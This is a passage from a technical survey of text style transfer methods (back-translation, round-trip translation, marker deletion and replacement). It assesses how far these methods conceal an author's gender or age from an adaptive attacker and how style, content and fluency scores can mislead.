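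Then they started the iterative back-translation. In each round, the negative-to-positive system rewrites all the real negative reviews, and the positive-to-negative system trains with the rewrites as inputs and the original reviews as correct answers. The same happens in the other direction.

If a rewrite keeps the wrong sentiment, this error can grow from round to round. To prevent this, a separate classifier Q estimates Q(t | y), the probability that sentence y has style t. Each system learns from the pairs and also learns to repeat its own rewrites, each weighted by Q(t | y). A rewrite scored at 0.95 gets strong reinforcement, and one scored at 0.02 gets almost none. The classifier discourages bad rewrites but does not remove them, because the bad pairs stay in the training data for the opposite direction.

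| Stage, on Yelp reviews | Intended sentiment | Bleu against human rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical system | 94.6% | 8.82 |
| Neural systems before back-translation | 70.5% | 15.81 |
| After back-translation, without classifier | 80.4% | 24.48 |
| After back-translation, with classifier | 96.6% | 22.79 |

Back-translation accounts for most of the gain in preserved wording, and the classifier for most of the gain in sentiment. Human annotators, who were harder to satisfy, rated 200 outputs per dataset for sentiment, meaning and grammar on scales of 1 to 5. A rewrite counted as a success if it scored at least 4 on all three. On Yelp, 33% succeeded, compared with 10% for the cross-aligned autoencoder by Shen and colleagues. One failure changed "the food was a bit of heaven" into "the food was a bit of sick".

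### One sentence through one training step

Subramanian and colleagues, whose tests had shown the old sentiment surviving adversarial training, replaced the discriminator with back-translation and needed neither a word table nor a statistical system. One network does all the rewriting, and an attribute label tells it which style to write. Its loss is

L = λ_AE Σ −log p(x | e(x_c), y) + λ_BT Σ −log p(x | e(d(e(x), ỹ)), y).

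Here x is a sentence with attribute y, x_c is a corrupted copy of it, e is the encoder, d is the decoder, and ỹ is a randomly drawn attribute value. The first term is the denoising loss and the second is the back-translation loss.

One of the paper's example sentences is "Gotta say that beard makes you look like a Viking", labelled "male". The denoising term first drops some words and shuffles others, perhaps producing "Gotta that say makes you look like Viking a". The decoder receives the encoding of this damaged sentence and the label "male", and has to produce the original. The label helps somewhat in guessing the missing word "beard", which is how the decoder learns to use the label.

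For the back-translation term, the encoder reads the undamaged sentence and the program draws a new label, say "female". The decoder uses that label to rewrite the sentence. The trained model's rewrite was "Gotta say that hair makes you look like a Mermaid", but early in training it would be much rougher. The encoder then reads the rewrite, the decoder receives the original label, "male", and the loss measures how improbable the original sentence is as the decoder's output.

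In an invented example, the network might give a probability of 0.9 to each of the eight words that the two sentences share, 0.25 to "beard" and 0.05 to "Viking". The loss is then 8 × 0.105 + 1.39 + 3.00 = 5.2. Training adjusts the network to lower this loss, which makes it more likely to turn "hair" into "beard" when the label is "male". Training treats the rewrite as a fixed input and does not backpropagate through the step that generated it.

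If the network had returned the sentence unchanged, all ten words might have got a probability of 0.9, and the loss would have been 1.05. Copying is the easiest way to lower the loss, which doesn't measure whether the rewrite looks female. The network has to learn to follow the label from the denoising term, whose weight falls from 1 to 0 over the first 300,000 steps.

A setting called the pooling window also discourages copying. The encoder produces one vector per word, and the decoder uses attention, weighing these vectors anew for each word it writes. With one vector for every input word, the decoder can easily copy the sentence word by word. Pooling divides the vectors into groups of w neighbours and merges each group into one vector by keeping the largest value in every position. If each word counts as one unit, the Viking sentence has ten vectors at w = 1, two at w = 5 ("Gotta say that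 beard makes" and "you look like a Viking"), and one at w = 10.

With a window of w = 1, the model tended to start copying its input quickly. With one vector for the whole sentence, it changed the attribute more easily but lost content. When the researchers removed attention from their model, the share of reviews with the requested sentiment rose from 87% to 93%, but Bleu against the input fell from 54.5 to 25.4. They used w = 5 in their best models. They also varied the window and the randomness of the rewrites used in training, and compared the resulting versions on Yelp sentences.

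| System | Intended sentiment | Bleu against human rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation, most change | 87% | 14.6 |
| Back-translation, intermediate | 85% | 24.2 |
| Back-translation, most literal | 74% | 31.2 |
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 72% | 6.8 |
| Input returned unchanged | 13% | 30.6 |

A high Bleu score doesn't show that a system changed the sentiment of a review. The unchanged review in the bottom row scores nearly as well as the most literal system, because a human who reverses the sentiment of a review also leaves most of its words alone. Human judges compared outputs from the back-translation model with those from a system that deletes and replaces attribute markers. They preferred the back-translation model in 54.4% of cases and the other system in 20.8%, with no preference in the rest.

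### The missing half of a parallel corpus

The loss above combines terms that work, but its form doesn't show what they jointly estimate. *A Probabilistic Formulation of Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (He, Wang et al., 2020) derives a similar loss from a model of the data. The paper treats the two collections as a parallel corpus with half of every pair missing. Each observed sentence x in one style has an unseen counterpart ȳ in the other. In the model, a language model p₂ for the other style generates ȳ, and a rewriting model then generates x from ȳ.

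The probability of x is a sum over every possible counterpart, which is too many to compute. A standard approximation replaces it with a lower bound that uses a second model q(ȳ | x) to guess the counterpart:

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | ȳ)] − KL(q(ȳ | x) ‖ p₂(ȳ)).

The first term asks how well one can recover x from the guessed counterpart, which is the back-translation loss. The KL divergence measures how far the guesses are from what the language model expects, and it splits into two parts:

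KL = −H(q) − E_q[log p₂(ȳ)].

One part favours rewrites that are probable in the target style, and the other, the entropy H(q) of the guesses, favours variety. A single network handles both directions, as in the model of Subramanian and colleagues.

When He and colleagues removed the entropy term from their training objective, the system often rewrote negative reviews as "I love this place". Its outputs had the right sentiment 88.4% of the time, but their Bleu score against human rewrites was 12.4, compared with 18.7 for the full objective. The full system also had higher Bleu scores than their reimplementation of Lample and colleagues' translation model on sentiment, formality and Shakespeare's English. Given "Send thy man away", the older model wrote "Send an excellent word", while the full system wrote "Send your man away".

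The KL term also has a consequence for privacy, although He and colleagues did not discuss it. Averaged over all the sentences in a collection, it equals

I(X;Ȳ) + KL(q(ȳ) ‖ p₂(ȳ)),

where q(ȳ) is the distribution of all the rewrites together. If a system rewrote women's reviews as men's, the second part would be small only when the rewritten reviews, taken together, resembled real men's reviews. That is the property an attacker would test who wanted to pick out the rewritten ones. The first part, however, is smaller the less the rewrite reveals about the original, and the reconstruction term pulls the other way. The balance depends on a weight that He and colleagues tuned for good rewriting. They did not test the method on authors' gender or age.

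### What counts as content

Subramanian and colleagues define content as "anything in x which does not depend on the attributes". Taken strictly, this means a visit to a spa is not content if women mention spas more often than men. The loss implies a looser definition, in which content is whatever helps to reconstruct the original. *A Hierarchical Reinforced Sequence Operation Method for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2019) openly adopts the looser definition because "defining *content* is not trivial".

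The reconstruction step receives the original label, so a rewrite can drop a clue that only repeats the label without making the original harder to restore. If every man wrote "wife" and every woman "husband", a system could write "spouse" for both and still restore the right word. Most clues also carry information that the label doesn't. In the earlier spa example, it is hard to tell from the author's gender alone whether a particular review mentions a spa, so dropping the mention makes the original harder to restore. Keeping it reveals a little about the author's gender, and the loss has no term that penalizes this.

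The training step holds the rewrite fixed, so this preference affects the rewriting only indirectly, because the same network both rewrites and reconstructs. Each time "spa" appears in both a rewrite and the original, the network learns to copy "spa" from input to output.

Denoising has a similar effect on unusual words. Li, Feng and Ou (2021) argue in *SE-DAE* that a denoising autoencoder has to restore everything in a sentence, so it treats rare style words as content and keeps them. On their formality data, an ordinary denoising autoencoder produced the intended style 29.2% of the time, compared with 13.4% for returning the input unchanged. To correct this, they inserted style words into the training inputs at random so that the network learned to remove them. Rare words matter for privacy because the tweets whose dialect Elazar and Goldberg's attackers recognised most reliably contained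 many of them.

The published rewrites show that the network also changes things that should stay the same under the loose definition. The beard became hair and the Viking became a Mermaid, although both described the person addressed, not the writer. In a restaurant review, "my wife and i always enjoy coming here for dinner" became "my husband and i always stop by here for lunch", and the rewrite recommended a veggie burrito instead of India Garden. When the requested age was over 65, a complaint that begins "You cheated on me" became one about cheating on America.

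These changes happen because training teaches the decoder which words go with which label, so it associates "beard" with "male" whether or not the beard is a fact. Some clues to the author's gender survive because they help the decoder reconstruct the text, and others turn into false statements because the label predicts a different word. A user cannot tell in advance which will happen to a given detail.

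The published examples also overstate how much gender changes. In the full Yelp test, a classifier detected the requested gender in 59.1% of the rewrites, compared with 87.4% for sentiment. Returning the input unchanged would have scored 50% on both, so the rewriting did not reliably change apparent gender.

### Into another language and back

Round-trip translation is based on the observation that ordinary translation loses some of the author's style. Rabinovich, Mirkin and colleagues (2016) measured this loss in *Personalized Machine Translation*, using speeches in the European Parliament and TED talks. Their classifier predicted the speaker's gender from passages of about 1,000 words, with equal numbers of men and women. It used only function words, such as "the" and "must", and sequences of three parts of speech, so it could make little use of the topic.

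| Texts | Original | Human translation | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, French to English | 81.4% | 75.0% | 77.6% |
| Parliament, German to English | 76.1% | 68.2% | 69.6% |
| Parliament, English to French | 77.3% | 56.5% | 60.1% |
| Parliament, English to German | 77.1% | 59.7% | 63.9% |
| TED, English to French | 80.4% | 73.8% | 70.7% |

Translation weakened the signal in every case, by between 4 and 21 points. Rabinovich and colleagues trained and tested a new classifier within each set of translations, so the figures apply to an adaptive attacker. The results don't cover round-trip translation, because each text was translated in only one direction.

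They are still relevant to round-trip translation. The translator receives only the French version when translating back, so the final text can reveal no more than that version does, just as an autoencoder's output was limited by its latent vector. The 60.1% for English speeches translated into French does not measure this limit, because a stronger classifier, or one with access to the topic, might have done better.

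Some signs of gender carried over from the source language into the translation. "Must" was a sign of a male speaker in original English speeches but of a female speaker in English translated from French, because "doit" and "doivent" are signs of a female speaker in French. An attacker trained on original English would misread this clue in the translations, while one trained on translations would use it.

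How much a translation reveals about the author's gender also depends on the translation system. Rabinovich and colleagues built systems with separate components for men's and women's speech. Gender prediction accuracy on French-to-English output rose from 77.6% to 81.4%, the same as on the French originals, with almost no change in translation quality.

Adelani and colleagues translated "thank u papi" into German, French and Chinese and back into English, on the view that "papi" suggests a Latino author. The German version ("Danke Papi") came back as "Thank you daddy" and the Chinese as "Thank you dad", because both contained ordinary words for a father. The French version ("merci papi") came back as "thank you papi", because it contained the same string of letters as the original and the translator copied it back. The spelling "u" disappeared in all three cases because none of the versions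 had an equivalent for it.

A marker disappears in translation when the other language cannot express it or the translator leaves it out. Adelani and colleagues note that some Japanese and Korean pronouns reveal the speaker's gender, and translating through English removes them. Translating into Italian can add a gender marker, because "I am tired" is "sono stanco" for a man and "sono stanca" for a woman. The translator has to pick a gender that the English sentence did not state, but that choice disappears when the sentence is translated back into English.

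The word "husband" has an equivalent in all these languages, so it survives round-trip translation, as Adelani and colleagues say of "me and my husband". Mentions of visits to spas survive too. Round-trip translation keeps these details because they are part of the meaning, so it cannot hide what they reveal. But it treats every author alike and needs no label, so there is no choice of target gender for an attacker to reverse.

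Translation can also change how a text's author comes across. Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari (2020), in *You Sound Just Like Your Father*, translated customer reviews with Google, Bing and DeepL and had classifiers guess the authors' gender and age. Women had written half of the German reviews, and the German classifier attributed 48% to women, but the English classifier attributed only 35 to 37% of the translations to women. English reviews sounded more female in German (58 to 59%), while the perceived gender balance barely changed in translations from French. Translations into English also made the authors seem older. Such a shift does not hide anything by itself, because if all the reviews sound more male by the same amount, an attacker can move the threshold for guessing "man" and still rank the authors as accurately as before.

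In *Style Transfer Through Back-Translation*, Prabhumoye, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2018) based a style transfer system on the finding of Rabinovich and colleagues. They trained English-to-French and French-to-English translators on about 5.4 million sentence pairs. To rewrite a sentence, the system translates it into French and runs the French through the encoder of the second translator, which gives a latent vector. A new decoder for each style replaces the second translator's own and writes the English sentence from this vector. Each new decoder is trained with a reconstruction loss and a loss from a classifier that checks for the wanted style, while the translators stay fixed.

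Adelani and colleagues class this system with the cross-aligned autoencoder, among the methods that separate content from style, because it uses a latent vector. It could equally belong with the translation methods, since it uses a translator instead of a discriminator to weaken the old style.

Prabhumoye and colleagues compared their back-translation method with the cross-aligned autoencoder on three attributes. Eleven judges saw each original sentence with both rewrites and chose the rewrite that better kept its meaning.

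| Attribute | Intended style, French pivot | Intended style, cross-aligned | Judges preferring French pivot | Judges preferring cross-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 57.0% | 60.4% | 43.4% | 15.2% |
| Political slant | 88.0% | 75.8% | 39.6% | 14.6% |
| Sentiment | 87.2% | 80.4% | 23.2% | 35.9% |

The judges had no preference in the remaining cases. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated fluency at 2.91 on average for the pivot system and 2.70 for the autoencoder.

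The result for gender depends on telling the judges that they could "ignore if food items are changed". The system turned "my wife ordered country fried steak and eggs" into "my husband ordered the chicken salad and the fries". In a restaurant review, this changes most of what the customer reported, and the new order fits a stereotype about women. The French translation presumably kept the wife and the steak. The decoder for women's reviews, trained with a classifier loss weighted at 15, replaced them.

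Prabhumoye and colleagues guessed that translating text through Chinese, which is more distant from English than French is, would preserve less of the author's style but produce worse English. They did not test this, and they listed anonymising gender and age as future work.

*RT-SFT* (Liu and Koehn, 2026) uses round-trip translation to make the training pairs that style transfer lacks. Translation models trained on very large general collections tend towards generic phrasing, so a round trip turns a line of Shakespeare into something close to plain English. Liu and Koehn pair this output with the original line to train a language model to turn plain English into Shakespeare's style. They trained their translation models on 241 million English–Chinese and 1.1 billion German–English sentence pairs, and built training pairs for four styles.

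Liu and Koehn also tested putting a new input through round-trip translation before the language model rewrites it. This raised the share of outputs in the wanted style for all four styles, from 73.1% to 84.2% for Shakespeare and from 55.6% to 61.2% for formal English. The gain was smallest, at one point, for removing insults, where the original and the rewrite differ by only a few words and the round trip has little style to remove. BLEU against human rewrites fell for all four, by 1.3 points for Shakespeare and 2.5 for formal English, which Liu and Koehn attribute to meaning drifting in translation. All four were styles of the text itself, and they did not try to infer anything about who wrote it.

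## Deleting and replacing the words that mark an attribute

The translation systems rewrite the whole sentence, so changing the apparent gender could also change what a customer ate. Methods in the third family assume that a few words mark the attribute, and they leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. Most later work in this family builds on the system in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2018). In the paper's example, "The chicken was delicious", only "delicious" expresses a sentiment. The other words can stay, and they also narrow the choice of replacement, because "bland" fits after "the chicken was" and "rude" does not.

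### Finding the markers

The system counts how often each phrase of up to four words occurs in each collection of training sentences. The salience of a phrase u for an attribute value v is

s(u, v) = (count(u, D_v) + λ) / (count(u, D_other) + λ),

where D_v is the collection with value v, D_other holds the sentences with any other value, and λ is a smoothing constant that Li and colleagues set to 1. A phrase is a marker of v if its salience exceeds a threshold γ.

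Suppose a phrase occurs 150 times in positive reviews and 9 times in negative ones. Its salience for "positive" is (150 + 1) / (9 + 1) = 15.1, just above the threshold of 15 for the Yelp reviews. One more occurrence in a negative review would lower it to 151 / 11 = 13.7, and the phrase would count as content. Li and colleagues chose the thresholds by reading the resulting lists of markers and adjusting slightly on held-out data. They used 5.5 for Amazon reviews and 5 for image captions.

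Without smoothing, a phrase that occurred once in positive reviews and never in negative ones would have an infinite salience. With λ = 1, its salience is 2, and a phrase that only positive reviews contain needs at least 15 occurrences to become a Yelp marker. This keeps out phrases that appear in only one group by chance, but it also keeps out rare spellings such as "Bestfrand", which helped Elazar and Goldberg's attackers to recognise a writer's dialect. A spelling that one group used five times and the other never used would have a salience of only 6.

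The formula compares raw counts, and the Yelp training data contain 270,000 positive sentences but only 180,000 negative ones. A common phrase therefore becomes a positive marker if it is about 10 times as frequent per sentence in positive reviews as in negative ones, but it has to be over 22 times as frequent in negative reviews to become a negative marker.

### Filling the gaps

To rewrite a positive sentence, the system deletes every positive marker and treats the remaining words as the content. It then searches the negative collection for the sentence with the most similar content, judging similarity by shared words and giving more weight to rare ones. It takes the negative markers from that sentence.

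Li and colleagues compared four ways of producing the output, which they tried on "my husband got a ruben sandwich, he loved it". The simplest returns the retrieved sentence unchanged. Here that was "i got the club sandwich and my mom got the chicken salad sandwich", which is fluent but describes another customer's meal. A template method puts the retrieved markers where the deleted ones were, and produced "my husband got a ruben sandwich, don't care". The other two methods use neural networks. One receives the content and the label "negative". The other, which is the full method, receives the content and the retrieved markers, and produced "my husband got a ruben sandwich, it was too dry."

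The full method learns by rebuilding each training sentence from its own content and its own markers. These pieces always fit together, so the network could learn to join them without changing a word. In use, the markers come from a different sentence and often don't fit. Li and colleagues therefore add noise to the training inputs. With probability 0.1, the program swaps a marker for another of the same style that differs by one word, for example "was very rude" for "very rude". The network still has to produce the original sentence, so it learns to add or drop small words around a marker.

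To rewrite a sentence, the system tries the markers of the ten most similar sentences. It keeps the output to which a language model trained on the target style assigns the highest probability.

Crowd workers rated 400 outputs per dataset for grammar, content and the target attribute. An output counted as a success if it scored at least 4 out of 5 on all three, the same rule as in the evaluation by Zhang and colleagues. For the captions, the task was to make factual descriptions romantic or humorous.

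| System | Yelp | Amazon | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 14% | 7% | 16% |
| Retrieved sentence, unchanged | 25% | 17% | 27% |
| Template | 21% | 19% | 33% |
| Network with content and label | 24% | 24% | 32% |
| Network with content and retrieved markers | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Human rewrites | 75% | 44% | 56% |

Even the two methods without a neural rewriter beat the three adversarially trained systems in the comparison, one of which is in the table. The gap to the human rewrites is still wide on Yelp but narrower on Amazon, mostly because judges accepted fewer than half of the human rewrites there.

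### Do people change the same words?

Li and colleagues also used the human rewrites to check their main assumption, that a few marker words carry the sentiment. If that is true, people who reverse the sentiment of a review should change the words that the system marks and keep the rest. On Yelp, people kept 61% of the words marked as content and changed 72% of those marked as attribute. On Amazon, they kept 71% and changed 54%. On the captions, they kept 50% of the content words.

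Many of the disagreements were harmless. In a sample from Yelp, 70% of the content words that people changed were unimportant, such as "whole" in "whole experience", and another 18% were paraphrases. The remaining 12% were sentiment words that the system missed. When people kept a marker, they usually reversed the sentiment by changing a word next to it, as when "don't like" became "like".

The assumption therefore holds fairly well for sentiment, an attribute that people can see. A crowd worker asked to make a positive review negative knows which words to change. It is much less clear which words to change to make a restaurant review sound as if a man wrote it. Li and colleagues did not test authors' gender or age, and they acknowledge that in some problems content and attribute do not separate cleanly at phrase boundaries.

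Whether a word counts as content or as a marker also depends on the attribute. The full method kept "husband" as content when it rewrote the sandwich review, but the word would be one of the clearest markers if the attribute were gender.

### Learned deletion and tagging

A frequency list ignores context, so it deletes a marker wherever it occurs. In *Transforming Delete, Retrieve, Generate Approach for Controlled Text Style Transfer*, Sudhakar, Upadhyay and Maheswaran (2019) used a classifier to choose the words instead. They trained BERT to recognise the style of a sentence. BERT contains many attention heads, each of which gives every word in the sentence a weight. For each head, the researchers deleted the most heavily weighted words from a set of validation sentences and measured how uncertain the classifier became. They then took the head whose deletions left the classifier least certain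 and used its weights to choose which words to delete from new sentences. In "The restaurant was big and spacious", the method should delete "big" and "spacious".

Annotators checked the deletions in 200 sentences from the sentiment data. The new method removed all the style words in 89% of them and wrongly removed other words in 12%, compared with 67% and 29% for the frequency list. *Stable Style Transformer* (2020) also selects the words to delete with a pre-trained classifier, but needs neither a marker dictionary nor attention weights.

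Sudhakar and colleagues also replaced the generator with GPT, an early OpenAI language model pretrained on more than 7,000 books. The better of their two versions received only the content and the target style. Judges compared how well this version and the French-pivot system of Prabhumoye and colleagues kept the content of restaurant reviews labelled by the author's gender. They preferred this version in 70% of judgments and the French-pivot system in 18%. They did not rate gender, which is hard for people to assess. A classifier found the requested gender in 57.9% of this version's outputs and 52.9% of the French-pivot system's.

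All these methods need a marker to delete. In *Politeness Transfer*, Madaan, Setlur and colleagues (2020) worked on office emails, where the starting sentence often has none. "Send me the data" lacks the "could you please" of a polite request, but it is not rude. Their system, Tag and Generate, has two networks. The tagger either replaces markers with a placeholder or inserts a placeholder where a marker of the target style could go. The generator then replaces the placeholders with suitable phrases.

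Madaan and colleagues trained the inserting version on polite sentences alone. They cut out phrases such as "please" and taught the tagger to predict where the phrases had been. Each placeholder also records its position in the sentence, so the generator can learn that different phrases usually belong at the beginning and near the end. Neither network needs to find a similar sentence in the other collection, a step that made the older method slow and failed when the two collections covered different topics.

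On the reviews labelled by gender, a classifier found the requested gender in 82.2% of the outputs from Tag and Generate and 36.3% of those from the full method of Li and colleagues. Tag and Generate also kept more of the original wording, with a BLEU score against the input of 52.8 compared with 22.9.

For style transfer, 82.2% is a good result. For privacy, it is close to a complete attribute inversion. Because the test rewrote both women's and men's reviews, an attacker who reversed the classifier's answers would be right 82.2% of the time. Sudhakar and colleagues' own gender classifier was right 82% of the time on the original reviews. The two classifiers differ, but the comparison suggests that the rewriting costs an attacker who knows about it very little. (Adelani and colleagues later included Tag and Generate in their privacy tests.)

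### Twenty weak cues

Li and colleagues point out that deleting markers is like attacking a Naive Bayes classifier by removing its most informative features. For each word, such a classifier takes the ratio of how often one group uses it to how often the other does, then multiplies these ratios as if the words were independent. Salience is roughly this ratio, so deletion removes the largest factors from the product and leaves all the smaller ones.

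Imagine a review with twenty independent cues, such as common words, spellings and ways of opening a sentence. Each is 1.3 times as likely in a woman's review as in a man's. If one of them occurs 1,300 times in the women's collection and 1,000 times in an equally large men's collection, its salience is 1,301 / 1,001 = 1.3. The lowest threshold that Li and colleagues used was 5, so their method would leave all twenty cues in the text. If women and men write equally many reviews, the odds that a woman wrote this one are

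1.3²⁰ ≈ 190 to 1,

which is a probability of 99.5%.

Twenty cues rarely all point the same way. If thirteen pointed to a woman and seven equally strong ones to a man, the odds would be 1.3⁶, or about 5 to 1, and typical texts give weaker evidence than that. A cue of this strength points to the right group 1.3 / 2.3 = 56.5% of the time, so an attacker who goes with the majority of twenty cues is right about 72% of the time. But with 200 such cues, which several reviews by the same author might supply, the attacker is right about 97% of the time.

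Cues that tend to occur together provide less evidence than independent ones. If the twenty cues formed ten pairs, and the two cues in each pair always appeared together, the odds would fall from 190 to 1 to about 14 to 1. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, faced this problem with twelve *Federalist* papers that either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written. They added up weighted rates of ordinary words such as "by" and "to" as if the words were uncorrelated, and warned that they "are not quite". To correct for this, they calibrated the total on papers of known authorship that they had not used to choose the words. They concluded that Madison wrote all twelve.

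Their best single word was "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about once per six thousand, a ratio of about 18. With enough text, "upon" could pass even the Yelp threshold. Hamilton's and Madison's rates for "by" and "to" overlap heavily, so a marker list would miss these words, but they still shift the odds of authorship.

Lowering the threshold to 1.3 would catch the weak cues, but it would also remove a large part of the text.

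The deletion rule adds a new clue about the writer, because it removes only the markers of the style that a text already has. Applied to gender, it would delete "husband" from a woman's review but leave "wife" if she mentioned her brother's wife. It would delete "wife" from every man's review, so any "wife" left after the deletion would show that a woman wrote the text. A tool for hiding gender would have to delete the markers of both groups from every text.

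### How many words have to go

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, measured how much text must be deleted to remove gender from résumés. They used résumés from eight American IT firms, and the applicants had reported their own gender. They paired men and women with similar experience, degrees and skills, which gave 348,000 résumés. They then removed names, explicitly gendered words such as "salesman", and hobbies.

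A simple classifier that counts words still reached an AUROC of 0.75. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so random guessing would score 0.5. BigBird, a neural model for long documents, reached 0.82 on the same résumés. The researchers estimated how strongly each remaining word influenced BigBird's predictions and deleted the most influential words from the test résumés.

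| Further words removed | BigBird's AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 |

BigBird had used words such as "ballet" and "forklift" to predict gender, but also "seamlessly" and "technically". A second model, trained to predict which applicants would be called back, kept its accuracy until the AUROC for predicting gender had fallen to about 0.7, but it was useless by the time gender was almost unpredictable.

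These figures understate what an adaptive attacker could do, because Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain BigBird after the deletions.

*Bias in Bios* (2019) trained classifiers to predict gender from online biographies, after removing first names and words such as "she" and "mr". The training set had 1,000 men and 1,000 women in each of 21 occupations, so occupation could not reveal gender. The classifiers still predicted it correctly 65.5% and 68.2% of the time. Some of the remaining clues were obvious words that had not been deleted, including "husband" and "mother". But so many words, both common and rare, correlated with gender that the paper concluded deleting them all was infeasible.

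In *Measuring Differentiability*, Koppel, Schler and Bonchek-Dokow (2007) compared 21 nineteenth-century books with the other works of ten authors, using the 250 most frequent words. They trained a classifier to tell sections of each book from sections of the other works, deleted the six words it had relied on most, and repeated this with a new classifier in each round.

A program could at first tell Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The House of the Seven Gables* from his *Scarlet Letter* with an accuracy above 98%, but it relied largely on a few words such as "he" and "she". Its accuracy fell sharply once it had removed these words. For every pair by the same author, accuracy dropped steeply and was below 89% after six rounds of removing words. The same happened in only 5 of the 189 comparisons with a different author. In the rest, accuracy stayed higher or fell more gradually, even though the program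 had removed up to 36 of the 250 words.

A few words thus accounted for the differences between books by one author, which often come from the theme, while the differences between authors were spread over many words. The classifiers learned from whole books, so the result does not transfer directly to a single tweet. It also does not show that a trait such as gender is spread over as many words as an individual's style. The résumés are better evidence on that question.

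### A false statement or a missing one

Replacing a marker has a different cost from deleting it. One of the rewrites by Madaan and colleagues turned "my husband ordered the brisket" into "my wife ordered the brisket". The new sentence is false, whereas "One of us ordered the brisket" would be true and would only leave out who the other person was. (Simply deleting "my husband" leaves "ordered the brisket", which reads as if the reviewer had ordered it, so the gap usually needs a vaguer phrase.)

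The vaguer phrase can also be more private. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 women's reviews mention a husband, 100 of 1,000 men's reviews mention a wife, and no other reviews mention either. If a system swaps the two words, an attacker who knows this can identify the gender of all 200 authors with certainty. If the system writes "spouse" in both cases, the attacker can't infer an author's gender from that word.

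A word with a neutral meaning can also become a marker when it is used for only one group. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) found this in German résumés written by language models. The researchers gave each model the same 30 applicant profiles under 40 different names, then removed the names and merged gendered job titles, so that "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau", the male and female words for a specialist, became one form. Classifiers trained on the cleaned résumés still recovered the gender of the assigned name 82.5% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both older, small models.

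The strongest clue was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for the same thing, which the models used mainly in the résumés with women's names. A few words did mark gender, and the classifier for GPT-4o-mini used about five terms on average. A list of gendered words would not have included "Fachkraft", but comparing word frequencies might have found it. The applicants differed only in their names, so the results reflect the models' habits, not those of men and women who write their own résumés.

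Deleting words can also remove information the reader needs. Someone asking a health forum about her husband's symptoms may need to say that the patient is a man. But readers may ask for a missing fact, whereas they have no reason to ask about a false one. The usual scores barely change when "wife" replaces "husband", because the other four words in the brisket sentence stay the same and so does its sentiment.

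Marker methods at least make such changes easy to spot. Troiano and colleagues describe these methods as more explainable than adversarial systems because the words to be replaced are explicit. A program could show the author each marked word before publication and suggest a vaguer one. This would protect the author from false statements, but weak cues would remain because the program would not have marked them.

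## How the systems were scored, and why privacy was left out

Researchers judge a style transfer system on whether its outputs have the requested style, keep the content and read well. The 78.4% for the cross-aligned autoencoder was a style score, and the BLEU figures for the translation systems were content scores. Scoring a system on these three criteria doesn't involve anyone trying to learn about the author.

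### How researchers compute the scores

To score style, researchers train a classifier on original texts, run it on the rewrites and report the percentage it gives the requested label. *A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning* (Toshevska and Gievska, 2021) cites 20 papers that do this with a pre-trained classifier. *Text Style Transfer*, which compares 19 systems on the same data, used a classifier that labelled 97.2% of held-out Yelp reviews correctly but only 83.4% of held-out formal and informal sentences. Human rewrites on the formality task scored about 78%. A system that scored 90% on that task might have learned what the classifier responds to better than it had learned formality.

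The most common score for content is BLEU. It measures the proportions of the output's single words, word pairs, triples and four-word sequences that also occur in a comparison text, and takes the geometric mean of the four. An output shorter than the comparison text gets a lower score. The comparison text is a human rewrite where one exists, and otherwise usually the source sentence.

Suppose a system receives "my husband ordered the brisket and loved it" and changes "husband" to "wife". The output shares 7 of its 8 words with the source, 5 of its 7 pairs, 4 of its 6 triples and 3 of its 5 four-word sequences, so its score is

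100 × (7/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5)^¼ = 71.

The vaguer "one of us ordered the brisket and loved it" scores 59 by the same calculation, and the unchanged sentence scores 100. BLEU therefore ranks the sentence with the clue to the author's gender first, the false sentence second, and the true sentence without the clue last.

Some papers instead compare sentence embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. This measure hardly separates good systems from bad ones. In the comparison of 19 systems on Yelp, source BLEU ranged from 2.3 to 58.3, while cosine similarity stayed between 0.83 and 0.98.

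For fluency, researchers usually report perplexity. A language model estimates the probability p(wᵢ) of each word from the words before it, and the perplexity of a sentence of n words is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ)).

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. A lower perplexity means a more predictable sentence, which may just be one made of common words.

Combining the scores can hide a poor result on one of them. *Text Style Transfer* reports a harmonic mean of style accuracy, source BLEU, word overlap and the inverse of perplexity. The inverse of perplexity is so much smaller than the other three that the mean is almost exactly four divided by the perplexity. John and colleagues' system had the highest mean on Yelp because it had the lowest perplexity, 86, although its source BLEU was only 7.6.

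The scores also pull in different directions, as these results for sentiment transfer from *Revision in Continuous Space* (2019) show.

| Output | Intended sentiment | Word overlap with source | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence, unchanged | 0.1% | 100.0 | 22.9 |
| Retrieved sentence with the wanted sentiment | 98.4% | 15.8 | 25.7 |
| Network with content and retrieved markers | 89.5% | 49.4 | 96.1 |
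| Human rewrite | 91.8% | 47.2 | 76.9 |

The retrieved sentence is a real review of something else, and it scores higher than the human rewrite on both style and fluency. It has lost the original content, but only the overlap score reflects this.

### What a perfect style score means for privacy

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of reviews by women and men, and a classifier labels all the originals correctly. A system must make each review sound as if someone of the other gender wrote it. The table shows the results that three approaches to the task would produce.

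| What the system does | Style score | Accuracy of a fixed attacker | Accuracy of an attacker who knows of the rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves every review unchanged | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Removes every trace of gender | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reverses the apparent gender every time | 100% | 0% | 100% |

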